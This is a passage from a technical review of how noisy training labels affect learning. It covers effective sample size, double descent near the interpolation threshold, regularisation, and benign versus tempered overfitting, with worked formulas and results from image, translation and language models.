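The two-class rule also requires the noise to be unrelated to the input, and Angluin and Laird give an example where it isn't. Suppose 10% of inputs are of type a and 90% are of type b, and the correct label is positive for both. If 60% of the labels on a and 48% of those on b are wrong, then 49.2% are wrong overall, which is still less than half. But a classifier that labels only b positive disagrees with just 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong classifier, and more data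 will make this more likely.

### Corrupted text in language-model training

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use the idea of effective sample size in language-model pretraining. They take Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and add a measure of data quality Q, the share of training samples left uncorrupted:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ).

They cite the two-class rule as part of the theoretical case for this formula, approximating (1 − 2η)² by Q², where Q = 1 − η. The approximation is poor, because at 20% noise (1 − 2η)² is 0.36 and Q² is 0.64.

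Their experiments don't test the rule directly, because they corrupt text rather than labels. Subramanyam and colleagues trained a small model on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text, replacing half the text in up to half of the documents with random tokens. They also trained a translation model with 133 million parameters on up to 2 million sentence pairs, blanking out half the tokens in the corrupted pairs. The fitted γ was 0.40 for web text and 0.17 for translation. Because the theory suggests exponents of 1 or 2, they conclude that the models are more robust than it predicts.

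That comparison should use γ/β rather than γ, because in the paper's derivation γ is β multiplied by the exponent that governs effective data. This ratio is about 1.0 for web text and 0.7 for translation. An exponent of 1 means that corrupting half the documents did about as much harm as deleting them. The models were still more robust than the two-class rule predicts, since under that rule wrong labels also cancel correct ones. One plausible reason is that random tokens are spread over a vocabulary of 128,000, so the same wrong answer rarely recurs.

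### Why many classes tolerate more noise

Labels behave similarly when there are many classes. Symmetric noise then divides the wrong labels among K − 1 alternatives, and the correct class leads each of them by

s = (1 − η) − η/(K − 1) = 1 − ηK/(K − 1).

With two classes, s equals 1 − 2η. If the classes are equally common, the variance argument still holds with s in place of 1 − 2η, so each noisy label is worth about s² clean ones. At 40% noise, s² is 0.04 with two classes and 0.31 with ten, so matching clean labels takes about 25 times as much data with two classes but only 3.2 times as much with ten. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives the corresponding corrected loss, which multiplies the vector of per-class losses by the inverse of the matrix of noise probabilities.

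Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much higher levels of label noise. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and, for each one, added α images with labels drawn at random from all the classes. With ten classes and α = 100, the correct class gets about 11 of every 101 labels and each other class about 10. Although 89% of the labels are wrong, a four-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) scored 91% on MNIST test images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer network reached 85%. On ImageNet with α = 5, an 18-layer network had the correct class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Noise biased towards particular wrong classes reduced accuracy on MNIST by a similar amount, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other.

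In these experiments s = 1/(1 + α), so n correct labels diluted in this way are worth n(1 + α)s² = n/(1 + α) clean ones. At α = 100, MNIST's 60,000 training images are worth about 600 clean ones. The 91% is less surprising on this reading, because MNIST is easy enough to learn fairly well from a few hundred clean examples.

The formula also predicts that the number of correct labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 + α. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. This fivefold increase is close to the predicted factor of 51/11 ≈ 4.6. Rolnick and colleagues describe the overall trend as slightly faster than linear. The total number of examples, including the randomly labelled ones, rose from 22,000 to 510,000.

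Rolnick and colleagues explain this tolerance of wrong labels by how training averages over a batch. Uniformly random labels favour no class, so on average they pull the network towards giving every class the same probability. This lowers the network's confidence without changing which class it ranks first. When they trained directly on the averaged loss, which imitates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as α rose. In a small batch the random labels cancel only partly, so batches of 256 images tolerated noise better than batches of 32, and noisier data needed lower learning rates.

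The design limits what these results show about memorisation, because most of the experiments reused the same images, giving each its correct label once and random labels the other times. A network can't give one image several different answers, so it could not interpolate this data and had to average over the labels. Rolnick and colleagues also ran a check on MNIST with 2,500 correct labels, putting the random labels on separate images, and accuracy was essentially the same. However, the remaining 57,500 images allow at most 23 random labels for each correct one, and they do not report how many of the wrong labels the network fitted.

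They also observed that larger networks tended to lose less accuracy. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron with no hidden layers fell to 40%. Fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers declined more slowly, and the convolutional network did best. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network lost less than convolutional networks with four and six layers. But this is weak evidence that the number of parameters was the reason, because the networks also differed in design, and convolutional networks suit images better whatever their size.

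### Noisy labels or fewer labels for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually uses far fewer examples than these experiments, so errors have less room to average out. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* measures how many extra examples are needed to make up for wrong labels when training an encoder with 395 million parameters. The encoder reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a ticket, and picks an option. A language model wrote the 2,818 training rows and the 1,065 test items. The researchers changed some of the training labels but not the test labels.

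Besides symmetric noise, they tested confusable-pair noise, a form of systematic noise that always replaces a given correct label with the wrong one that clean-trained models most often favour. For example, a mislabelled question about logging in is always labelled as one about passwords. They ran the same tests on a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and character sequences. Trained on all the clean rows, the encoder scored 86.9% and the simpler classifier 85.9%.

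The researchers also estimated how many clean rows would have given the encoder the same accuracy as each noisy training set. With 20% symmetric noise, the full pool of 2,818 rows gave the same accuracy as about 1,098 clean rows, a ratio of 0.39. Half the pool with the same noise matched 481 clean rows, a ratio of 0.34. The noise lowered accuracy more with half the pool (5.6 points) than with the full pool (3.4 points), because accuracy rises more steeply with each added row when rows are scarce.

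These ratios come from a curve fitted to the encoder's results. The table instead interpolates between the measured dataset sizes, so that the same conversion works for both models.

| Wrong labels | Encoder: points lost | Encoder: value of a noisy row | Simpler classifier: points lost | Simpler classifier: value of a noisy row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% symmetric | 0.2 | curve too flat to tell | 3.1 | 0.57 |
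| 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 0.39 |
| 40% symmetric | 8.7 | 0.16 | 19.5 | 0.14 |
| 20% confusable-pair | 7.4 | 0.19 | 10.1 | 0.29 |

At 20% and 40% symmetric noise, the simpler classifier loses about twice as much accuracy as the encoder, although a noisy row is worth almost the same to both. The losses differ because the learning curves differ. With 564 clean rows, the encoder already scores 79.8% and the simpler classifier only 71.3%, so the same reduction in effective data lowers the simpler classifier's accuracy more. Under confusable-pair noise, a noisy row is worth less to the encoder, which may be partly because the researchers chose the pairs from the encoder's mistakes.

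The encoder's value at 20% noise is close to the two-class figure of 0.36, probably by coincidence. Most of the questions have between three and twelve options, for which s² lies between 0.49 and 0.61, so the noise did somewhat more harm than the many-class rule predicts. At 40% noise, the two-class rule is clearly wrong. It predicts 0.04, or about 110 clean rows, but the encoder scored only 74.3% with 143 clean rows, compared with 78.1% in the noisy run. The many-class rule predicts 0.16 to 0.32.

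The 0.2-point loss at 10% noise doesn't mean the wrong labels were harmless. By the many-class rule, they reduce the data to the equivalent of 2,000 to 2,200 clean rows, and the encoder was as accurate with 2,108 clean rows as with all 2,818. The same noise could cause a much larger loss in a smaller dataset. The 0.2-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

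All these values are rough, because the researchers ran each noisy setting on the encoder only once. Two clean runs on a fifth of the rows differed by 2.3 points. The test items come from the same language model as the training rows, and a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of their labels. The results provide little evidence about human labelling errors.

### Where model size comes in

Neither (1 − 2η)² nor s² depends on model size. In Angluin and Laird's formula, the number of candidate rules appears only in the separate factor ln(2N/δ), so a given noise rate multiplies the data requirement by the same amount however many rules there are. Subramanyam and colleagues keep the additive form of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and so assume that corruption raises every model's loss equally. They could not check this because they trained only one size of model per task.

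Even if label noise reduces the effective number of labels by the same factor for every model, the loss of accuracy can depend on model size, because models of different sizes have different learning curves. Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen2.5 probes gives an example. Suppose 20% of the true-or-false labels are flipped, so that D labels count as 0.36D clean ones.

| Labels | Error with the 7-billion-parameter model: clean, noisy | Error with the 72-billion-parameter model: clean, noisy |
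|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.446, 0.479 | 0.353, 0.433 |
| 2,000 | 0.255, 0.356 | 0.132, 0.216 |

With 200 labels, noise lowers the larger model's accuracy by 0.08 and the smaller model's by 0.03. With 2,000, the larger model loses slightly less accuracy than the smaller one (0.08 compared with 0.10). The larger model has the lower error throughout. These values are calculated, since Wu and Wei did not add noise, but they show that a difference in accuracy lost does not prove that two models handle wrong labels differently.

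The value of a noisy label can change with model size only if models of different sizes fit the noise differently. The classical derivations leave this out because they assume a learner too inflexible to fit each label separately, so errors on similar inputs average out. Natarajan and colleagues' bound, like the other classical guarantees, is useless for networks that can fit random labels.

The corrected loss can fail for the same reason. With the usual logistic loss, the subtracted part grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in the given label. A network that can fit every label can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by memorising the errors that the correction was meant to cancel.

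## Double descent: error around the point where a network can fit every label

The harm done by fitting wrong labels depends on whether a network can only just fit them or has capacity to spare. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which a training procedure can just fit every training label. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that as a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent. The classical U-shaped curve covers only the first fall and the rise.

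"Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off" reports an experiment with random-feature models trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. These are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training sets only the output weights. If several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The worst model had 10,000 features, one for each training image. It fitted the whole training set but was useless on new digits. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000. Two-layer networks with both layers trained followed a similar curve, and so did random forests, which average many decision trees.

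*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to work by Opper about three decades earlier, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18. The height of the error peak can be calculated exactly in a linear model.

### The peak in least squares

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the error for linear regression. Each example has p features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its label is a number, equal to a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². Given n examples, least squares finds the weights with the smallest squared training error, and if there is a tie it takes those with the smallest norm. On average, the noise in the training labels adds this much to the squared error on new examples:

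σ²p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

Between those sizes, the expected error is infinite. With 100 examples, the formulas give the following.

| Features p | Error added by label noise | Fits every label? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² | No |
| 90 | 10σ² | No |
| 110 | 11σ² | Yes |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | Yes |

Label noise harms the models with 50 and 200 features equally, even though only the 200-feature model fits every noisy label. The model with 1,000 features also fits every label, but noise harms it about a ninth as much.

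Suppose a model already fits 99 labels exactly and now has to fit the noise in the hundredth. It can't disturb the other 99 fits, so it can use only the part of the new example's feature vector that is perpendicular to the other 99 vectors. In 100 dimensions, only one direction is perpendicular to all 99. The perpendicular part has a typical length of 1, compared with 10 for the whole vector, and is sometimes far shorter. The shorter it is, the more the weights must change to fit the label, and large weights distort the predictions for every new input. In 1,000 dimensions, there are 901 perpendicular directions and the perpendicular part has a length of about 30, so a slight change in the weights is enough. Each noisy label then adds σ²/899 to the expected error on average, or 0.11σ² for all 100.

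Well below the threshold, the model has too few weights to fit each label separately, so the noise in different examples partly cancels out.

Belkin and colleagues also illustrate the contrast with two curves that pass through the same ten points. The curve built from 40 random features swings widely and has a weight norm of 695, while the one built from 4,000 features is smoother and has a norm of 159. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) similarly explains that, in general, the exact fits form a low-dimensional set at the threshold and that this set usually expands into many dimensions beyond it, so training can reach smoother solutions.

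This calculation uses numerical noise, but flipped labels have much the same effect. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, flipping a fraction η of them weakens the signal, as in the two-class rule, and adds noise with variance 4η(1 − η), which is 0.64 at a noise rate of 20%.

Total error may not fall even when noise does less harm, because the smallest-norm fit also shrinks the true pattern, and shrinks it more as p grows relative to n. In Belkin, Hsu and Xu's example, the model is fitted to 40 examples using a random subset of 100 relevant features. The largest model is best if the signal's variance is more than about 1.7 times the noise variance. Below that ratio, always predicting zero beats every model. If the most useful features are added first instead, the best model can lie below the threshold.

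### Double descent in image and translation networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in standard deep networks. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and a five-layer convolutional network, both trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). They also varied the size of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, on two translation datasets. For the image networks, they added symmetric noise to up to 20% of the training labels, chosen once and kept fixed. Training was long, at 4,000 epochs for the ResNets, and most runs used no weight decay or dropout.

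With correct CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the threshold. Label noise turned this plateau into a peak in clean test error, and more noise made the peak taller and moved it to wider networks. Beyond the peak, the error fell as width increased. The same wrong labels therefore raised the error more in a network near the threshold than in a much wider one. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared even without added noise. The least-squares formula allows for this, because relevant features missing from the model act as extra noise.

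A parameter count can't explain why the peak moves when only the labels change. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can almost fit:

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n examples is at most ε }.

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which the paper sets at 0.1. It hypothesises that raising the effective complexity lowers test error if it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error if the two are close. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so they lower the effective complexity, and the network must be wider to reach the threshold where the two are equal. Data augmentation also raises the width needed. The paper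 acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose ε or to predict how close the two must be for test error to rise, so the hypothesis can't be used to identify in advance which networks are at risk.

However, the definition does predict that training time affects test error, since a network can fit more examples the longer it trains. With 20% label noise, the test error of a wide ResNet-18 fell, rose around the time the network became able to fit the labels, and fell again. For networks of medium width, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so it was best to stop them early. The smallest networks kept improving throughout training. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when the error began to rise would have given a worse network.

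This second descent over training time seems to depend on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues did not see it in any run without added noise. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) also reports no double descent in the test error of convolutional networks at a noise rate of 0%, and stronger double descent at 60% than at 20%.

### What goes wrong at the peak

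If training at the threshold finds only one of several erratic fits, averaging separate fits should reduce the error. Nakkiran and colleagues took a majority vote over the predictions of five ResNets, each trained on CIFAR-10 with its own random 15% of wrong labels. This reduced the error most around the threshold.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested this further with five-layer convolutional networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels. The best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Near the threshold, ordinary training produced networks with an average loss of 8.659 nats, because they made confident predictions about random labels. Cheng and Spiegel also trained eight networks with a method that adds random noise to each training step, so that it samples many plausible sets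 of weights instead of settling on one. The average of their predictions had a loss of 2.303 nats. At a noise rate of 20%, ordinary training again produced a peak, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

The sampling method also penalises large weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A further test averaged networks from ordinary training. With 20% noise, averaging at least 32 networks removed the earlier rise in error between two widths. With random labels, the loss still rose when 16 networks were averaged. Averaging helps, but removing the peak by averaging alone may take many networks.

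*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports on ResNet-18s of 16 widths trained with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise. It splits the test error into the error of a separate decoder that reads the network's internal features and the rate at which that decoder disagrees with the network's own answer. Only the disagreement peaks near the threshold. This suggests that the features remain usable there and that the extra error comes mostly from how the network turns them into an answer.

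### When more data makes the error worse

Adding examples usually lowers test error, but it also moves the threshold to larger models. A model of fixed size that was comfortably past the threshold can therefore land on the peak. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows how this happens in least squares. With d features and n < d examples, the error beyond the unavoidable noise in the test labels is approximately

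(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n / (d − n),

where ‖β‖² is the squared norm of the true weights. The first term is the part of the true pattern that the model has not yet seen, and it shrinks with every example. The second is the harm from noise, which grows as n approaches d. For d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the sum falls to 0.19 at 900 examples and then climbs to 1.00 at 990. Setting the derivative to zero puts the turning point at n = d(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, more data therefore begins to hurt after 500 examples.

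In Nakkiran and colleagues' translation experiments, some transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. Convolutional networks of certain widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, did no better with four times as many images. Much smaller and much larger networks benefited from the extra data as usual.

The rule that extra noisy labels add to the effective sample size fails near the point where a network can only just fit every label, because the network has to fit the errors instead of averaging over them. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped training each network at its best epoch, although they know of no reason why it couldn't.

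### How regularisation removes the peak

The peak may be due more to poor training than to model size, since most of these experiments used little or no regularisation. The main theorems in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) concern ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For uncorrelated, normally distributed features with equal variance, the paper proves that the expected test error never rises with more data if λ has its best value. It proves the same for larger models when each model is trained on a random projection of the inputs.

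Plain least squares multiplies the noise in each direction of the data by 1/s, where s (the singular value) measures how much the training examples vary along that direction. Near the threshold some of these values are close to zero, so the noise explodes. Ridge regression replaces 1/s with

s / (s² + λ),

which shrinks to zero along with s and can never exceed 1/(2√λ). The best penalty is λ = dσ²/‖β‖², so noisier labels call for a stronger one.

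For the example with 1,000 features, the best λ is 10. The table gives the error beyond the unavoidable noise, calculated from the formulas above and a standard approximation for large random matrices.

| Examples | Clean labels | Noisy labels, no penalty | Noisy labels, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
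| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.095 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In this example, tuning the penalty makes the error fall steadily and keeps the harm from noise at the threshold finite and modest. That harm, which is the difference between the clean column and the last one, is still greatest at the threshold. It is 0.010 at 500 examples, 0.095 at 1,000 and 0.010 again at 2,000.

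Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues found a similar improvement in convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. As width increased, the error peaked with little or no weight decay but fell almost steadily with the best weight decay for each width. No single value was best for every width, so a researcher who uses one default value throughout can still see a peak. The error of Kim and colleagues' language models, described earlier, also peaked until the researchers tuned weight decay for each size. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger models.

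The theorems also assume that labels are equally noisy for every input, and the same paper gives a counterexample where they are not. Most examples have a reliable label, but a rare kind of input has a label that is pure noise. Even with the best penalty for each training set size, going from one training example to two raises the expected error from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The increase is tiny, but it occurs because one penalty has to serve both the inputs with reliable labels and those with unreliable ones. Instance-dependent label noise creates the same conflict.

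Early stopping usually removes the peak too, because the network never reaches interpolation. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, where the peak remained even when each network was stopped at its best epoch. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that routine regularisation may explain why double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. For language models, another likely reason is that single-epoch pretraining ends far short of interpolation.

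### Tests on newer kinds of model

Fine-tuning brings large models back towards the threshold, because the datasets are small. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) studied LoRA, a popular adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank, and a higher rank gives the adapter more capacity. Ma fine-tuned DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20% symmetric noise, and compared each rank with ordinary training of the same weight matrices.

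| What was trained | Weights trained, relative to ordinary training | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.007 | 1.571 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.44 | 2.102 |
| LoRA, rank 192 | 1.33 | 2.069 |
| LoRA, rank 768 | 5.33 | 1.953 |
| The matrices themselves | 1 | 1.979 |

As adapter rank increased, the loss rose to a peak and then fell, but even at rank 768 it stayed well above its value at rank 1. For this model, the smallest adapter was the least affected by noise. Raising the noise rate from 10% to 60% made the peak higher, and rank 1 still had the lowest loss. Human labelling errors produced a higher peak than artificial ones.

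The parameter count was also a poor guide to the threshold in this experiment. The output layer alone had 19,300 trainable weights for 5,000 images, yet training accuracy did not reach 99% until the rank was 24, and the loss peaked at rank 64. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 moved the peak to rank 32, as expected from effective model complexity. When Ma chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time on correctly labelled validation images, the rise in loss from rank 1 to the peak shrank from 0.53 nats to 0.16. Every model selected this way had stopped training before it fitted all the labels.

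Other models followed different curves. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 news articles with 20% wrong labels, had a slightly lower loss at rank 448 than at its best rank before the peak, though ordinary training of the same matrices still did better. Swin-Tiny, another vision transformer, had no peak; its loss rose with rank. ResNet-18s trained from scratch on the same noisy CIFAR-100 images completed the second descent, ending 0.658 nats below their earlier minimum. When a vision transformer was trained from scratch, its loss rose by 3.23 nats and then fell by only 0.56. Ma links this to a later rise in loss that other researchers have seen in very wide networks under heavy noise.

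The second descent can be of little use, as it is in diffusion models, which generate images. These models learn to predict random noise added to training images, so their targets are noisy by design even though no label is wrong. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on photographs of faces. They found a peak in test loss, but at much larger network sizes than in ordinary regression, because each image appears with many samples of noise and the model has to fit them all. The test loss began to rise long before the peak, and after the peak it settled above its earlier minimum. In this task, the smooth fits that training tends to produce lead the model to reproduce its training images. Large networks whose training was stopped early still did better than unregularised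 networks of any size.

### What this means for comparing network sizes

Sensitivity to label noise is greatest near the threshold, so a comparison between two networks depends on where each lies relative to it. In the least-squares example, increasing the number of features from 50 to 90 makes the noise ten times as harmful, while increasing it from 110 to 1,000 makes the noise a hundredth as harmful. Increasing it from 50 to 200 makes no difference. Every model beyond the threshold fits 100% of the wrong labels, so that share can't be used to measure the improvement there.

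Far above the threshold for fitting every label, a model's exact size matters less. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted polynomials to noisy samples of several curves. They had to choose the number of terms carefully below the threshold, but any sufficiently large number above it worked about equally well.

Adding label noise also moves the threshold towards larger networks, which complicates experiments that train the same network on clean and noisy labels. A network with more capacity than it needs to fit the clean labels may have only just enough to fit the noisy ones. It will then lose a lot of accuracy, and a wider version might lose much less.

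## When fitting wrong labels does little harm and when it does much

In the least-squares example, a model with ten features per training example fits every noisy label, yet the noise barely affects its predictions. Theory shows that a model can fit wrong labels with almost no harm to its predictions under fairly special conditions, but the image networks researchers have tested mostly don't meet them. Their clean test error stays well above zero however much noisy data they are trained on.

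### Nearest neighbours and three kinds of overfitting

Suppose two classes of image are so distinct that an image's closest matches in the training set always belong to its own class, and that 20% of the training labels are flipped. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. It interpolates, because every training image is its own closest match. It misclassifies a new image whenever the copied label is wrong, so its clean test error is 20%. With ten times as much data, the closest match would be more similar, but its label would still be wrong 20% of the time.

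A majority vote among several neighbours lowers the error to 10.4% with three neighbours, 5.8% with five, 1.2% with eleven and 0.1% with 21. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the size of the training set, for instance in proportion to its logarithm, they all stay close to the new image and the error falls to zero. However, the vote does not interpolate, because the neighbours of a mislabelled training image usually outvote it.

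*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by this long-run behaviour. For K equally common classes, the categories are as follows.

| Overfitting | Clean test error as the training set grows | Squared error in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest error any classifier could reach | Approaches the best possible value |
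| Tempered | Settles above that, but below chance | Settles at a higher, finite value |
| Catastrophic | Approaches chance, 1 − 1/K | Grows without limit |

Overfitting is tempered when a model copies the label of the single nearest neighbour, and catastrophic when a regression model is kept exactly at the interpolation threshold. Some methods interpolate benignly. One example is a weighted average of all the training labels, where an example's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it. At a training input, that example's own label outweighs all the others. Elsewhere, the errors in many labels average out, so the fitted function follows the true pattern except for a narrow spike at each wrong label.

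The categories describe what happens as the dataset grows without bound, so they don't measure the harm at any particular dataset size. A tempered method might lose a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy or thirty points.

### How a linear model can absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm exact fit is benign. The least-squares example gave every feature the same variance, but real data vary much more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the data's principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Bartlett and colleagues use two "effective ranks" to measure how many directions remain after the k strongest:

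r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are small. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a fixed constant. If k* is small compared with n, label noise of variance σ² adds an expected error of

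σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors. If k* is not small, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

Suppose the inputs of 1,000 examples have ten strong directions with variance 1 and a million weak directions with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10 and R₁₀ is a million, so the added error is about (0.01 + 0.001)σ². The 0.01σ² term is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy labels.

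The 0.001 comes from fitting the noise exactly. Each input's component in the weak directions has a squared length of about 100, while the inner product of two different inputs' weak components is typically 0.1. To fit one label's noise, the model can add a small multiple of that input's weak component to its weights. This moves the prediction for that input to its noisy label and changes the prediction for any other input by about a thousandth as much. The changes from 1,000 noisy labels have random signs, so together they add a variance of 1,000 × (0.001)²σ² = 0.001σ².

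There must be many weak directions, but their total variance must be small compared with n, or the model will store the true pattern in them too. In the example the total variance is 100, so the fit recovers about 1,000/(1,000 + 100) = 91% of the true weights in the strong directions. If each weak direction had a hundred times the variance, the fit would recover only 9%.

As in ordinary least squares, more data can make the noise more harmful. With 100,000 examples and the same million weak directions, the added error rises to about 0.1σ². Overfitting stays benign only if either the number of weak directions grows faster than the number of examples, or a fixed distribution has infinitely many directions whose variances shrink at almost exactly the right rate. In the second case, overfitting is benign if the variances are λ_k = 1/(k ln^β(k + 1)) with β > 1, but not if they are λ_k = 1/k^α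 for any α > 1. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard very high but finite dimension as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

The theorem assumes that inputs and labels average zero, which is easy to arrange, and makes several other assumptions that real networks may not satisfy.

| Assumption | Trained networks |
|---|---|
| The model is linear in its weights, and the true pattern is linear in the features | Roughly true of extremely wide networks whose weights barely move in training. Ordinary networks also learn their features. |
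| There are enough directions to fit every label | True of the image networks that fitted random labels. |
| Training finds the exact fit with the smallest norm | Gradient descent from zero weights does this in linear regression. Networks start from random weights, and developers often stop training before interpolation. |
| The data combine independent components without extreme values | False even for extremely wide networks, according to Bartlett and colleagues. |
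| The noise averages zero for every input, has no extreme values and never disappears | Close to true for symmetric noise. Systematic noise shifts the average label, and human errors are rare on clear images. |

Recent theory confirms that the harm depends on details such as the distribution of the data. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to fits that minimise other norms. It finds that normally distributed data and other data can give very different results, even for the well-studied fit that minimises the sum of the absolute weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) covers classifiers that add a constant to their score, as most practical ones do. For noisy labels, its conditions include a total input variance of at least the order of n^1.5/η. If every feature has variance 1, meeting this condition with 50,000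 examples takes more than 11 million features, ignoring constants, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so overfitting may still be benign with fewer features.

### Infinite width is not enough

Adding parameters to a network doesn't add dimensions to its inputs. Mallinar and colleagues studied the extreme case through kernel regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to each training input. Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a usually infinite set of features, and an infinitely wide network trained to completion behaves like a kernel regression model.

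For an exact fit to a large dataset, they approximate the test error, including the noise in the test labels, by

σ² n / (n − ΣL_i²), with L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ).

Here L_i lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model has learned direction i, and κ is the value that makes the L_i sum to n. If the model learns n directions completely and none of the others, ΣL_i² equals n and the error is infinite. If it learns a huge number of directions very slightly, ΣL_i² is small compared with n and the error is close to σ², the best possible. When λ_i = 1/i^α, ΣL_i² approaches n(α − 1)/α and the error approaches ασ², which is an example of tempered overfitting.

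For networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs) and inputs of dimension d, α is (d + 1)/d. The lasting harm is then of order σ²/d, even with infinite width and unlimited data. It is small when d is large, but adding parameters does not reduce it. A Gaussian kernel, whose λ_i shrink faster than any power of i, is catastrophic. Adding a ridge penalty makes all these models benign, and early stopping has a similar effect. The formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, though it closely matched simulations.

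*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also points out that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. It argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, looked for benign overfitting in ordinary image classifiers. By their practical definition, overfitting is benign if performance on held-out images doesn't get worse as the network fits more of its training set. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs interpolated the data and overfitted benignly. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-101 for 160 epochs instead of the usual 90, and its test loss rose as it fitted more of the training images. The revised version of the paper uses a ResNet-50 and extends training to 500 epochs.

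Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's label noise and its size. By their rough count, the networks had about 10⁷ parameters for 10⁶ images. They support this explanation with a theorem about linear classifiers with p weights, trained on n examples from two bell-shaped clusters. The theorem assumes that the clusters are far apart and that the ratio r = p/n stays fixed as n grows. The interpolating classifier's error then falls towards zero if the labels are correct, but stays above a positive constant if a fraction η of them are flipped. Stopping training early still brings the error towards zero when labels are flipped. Earlier work had proved that interpolation is benign in similar models if p grows sufficiently faster than n.

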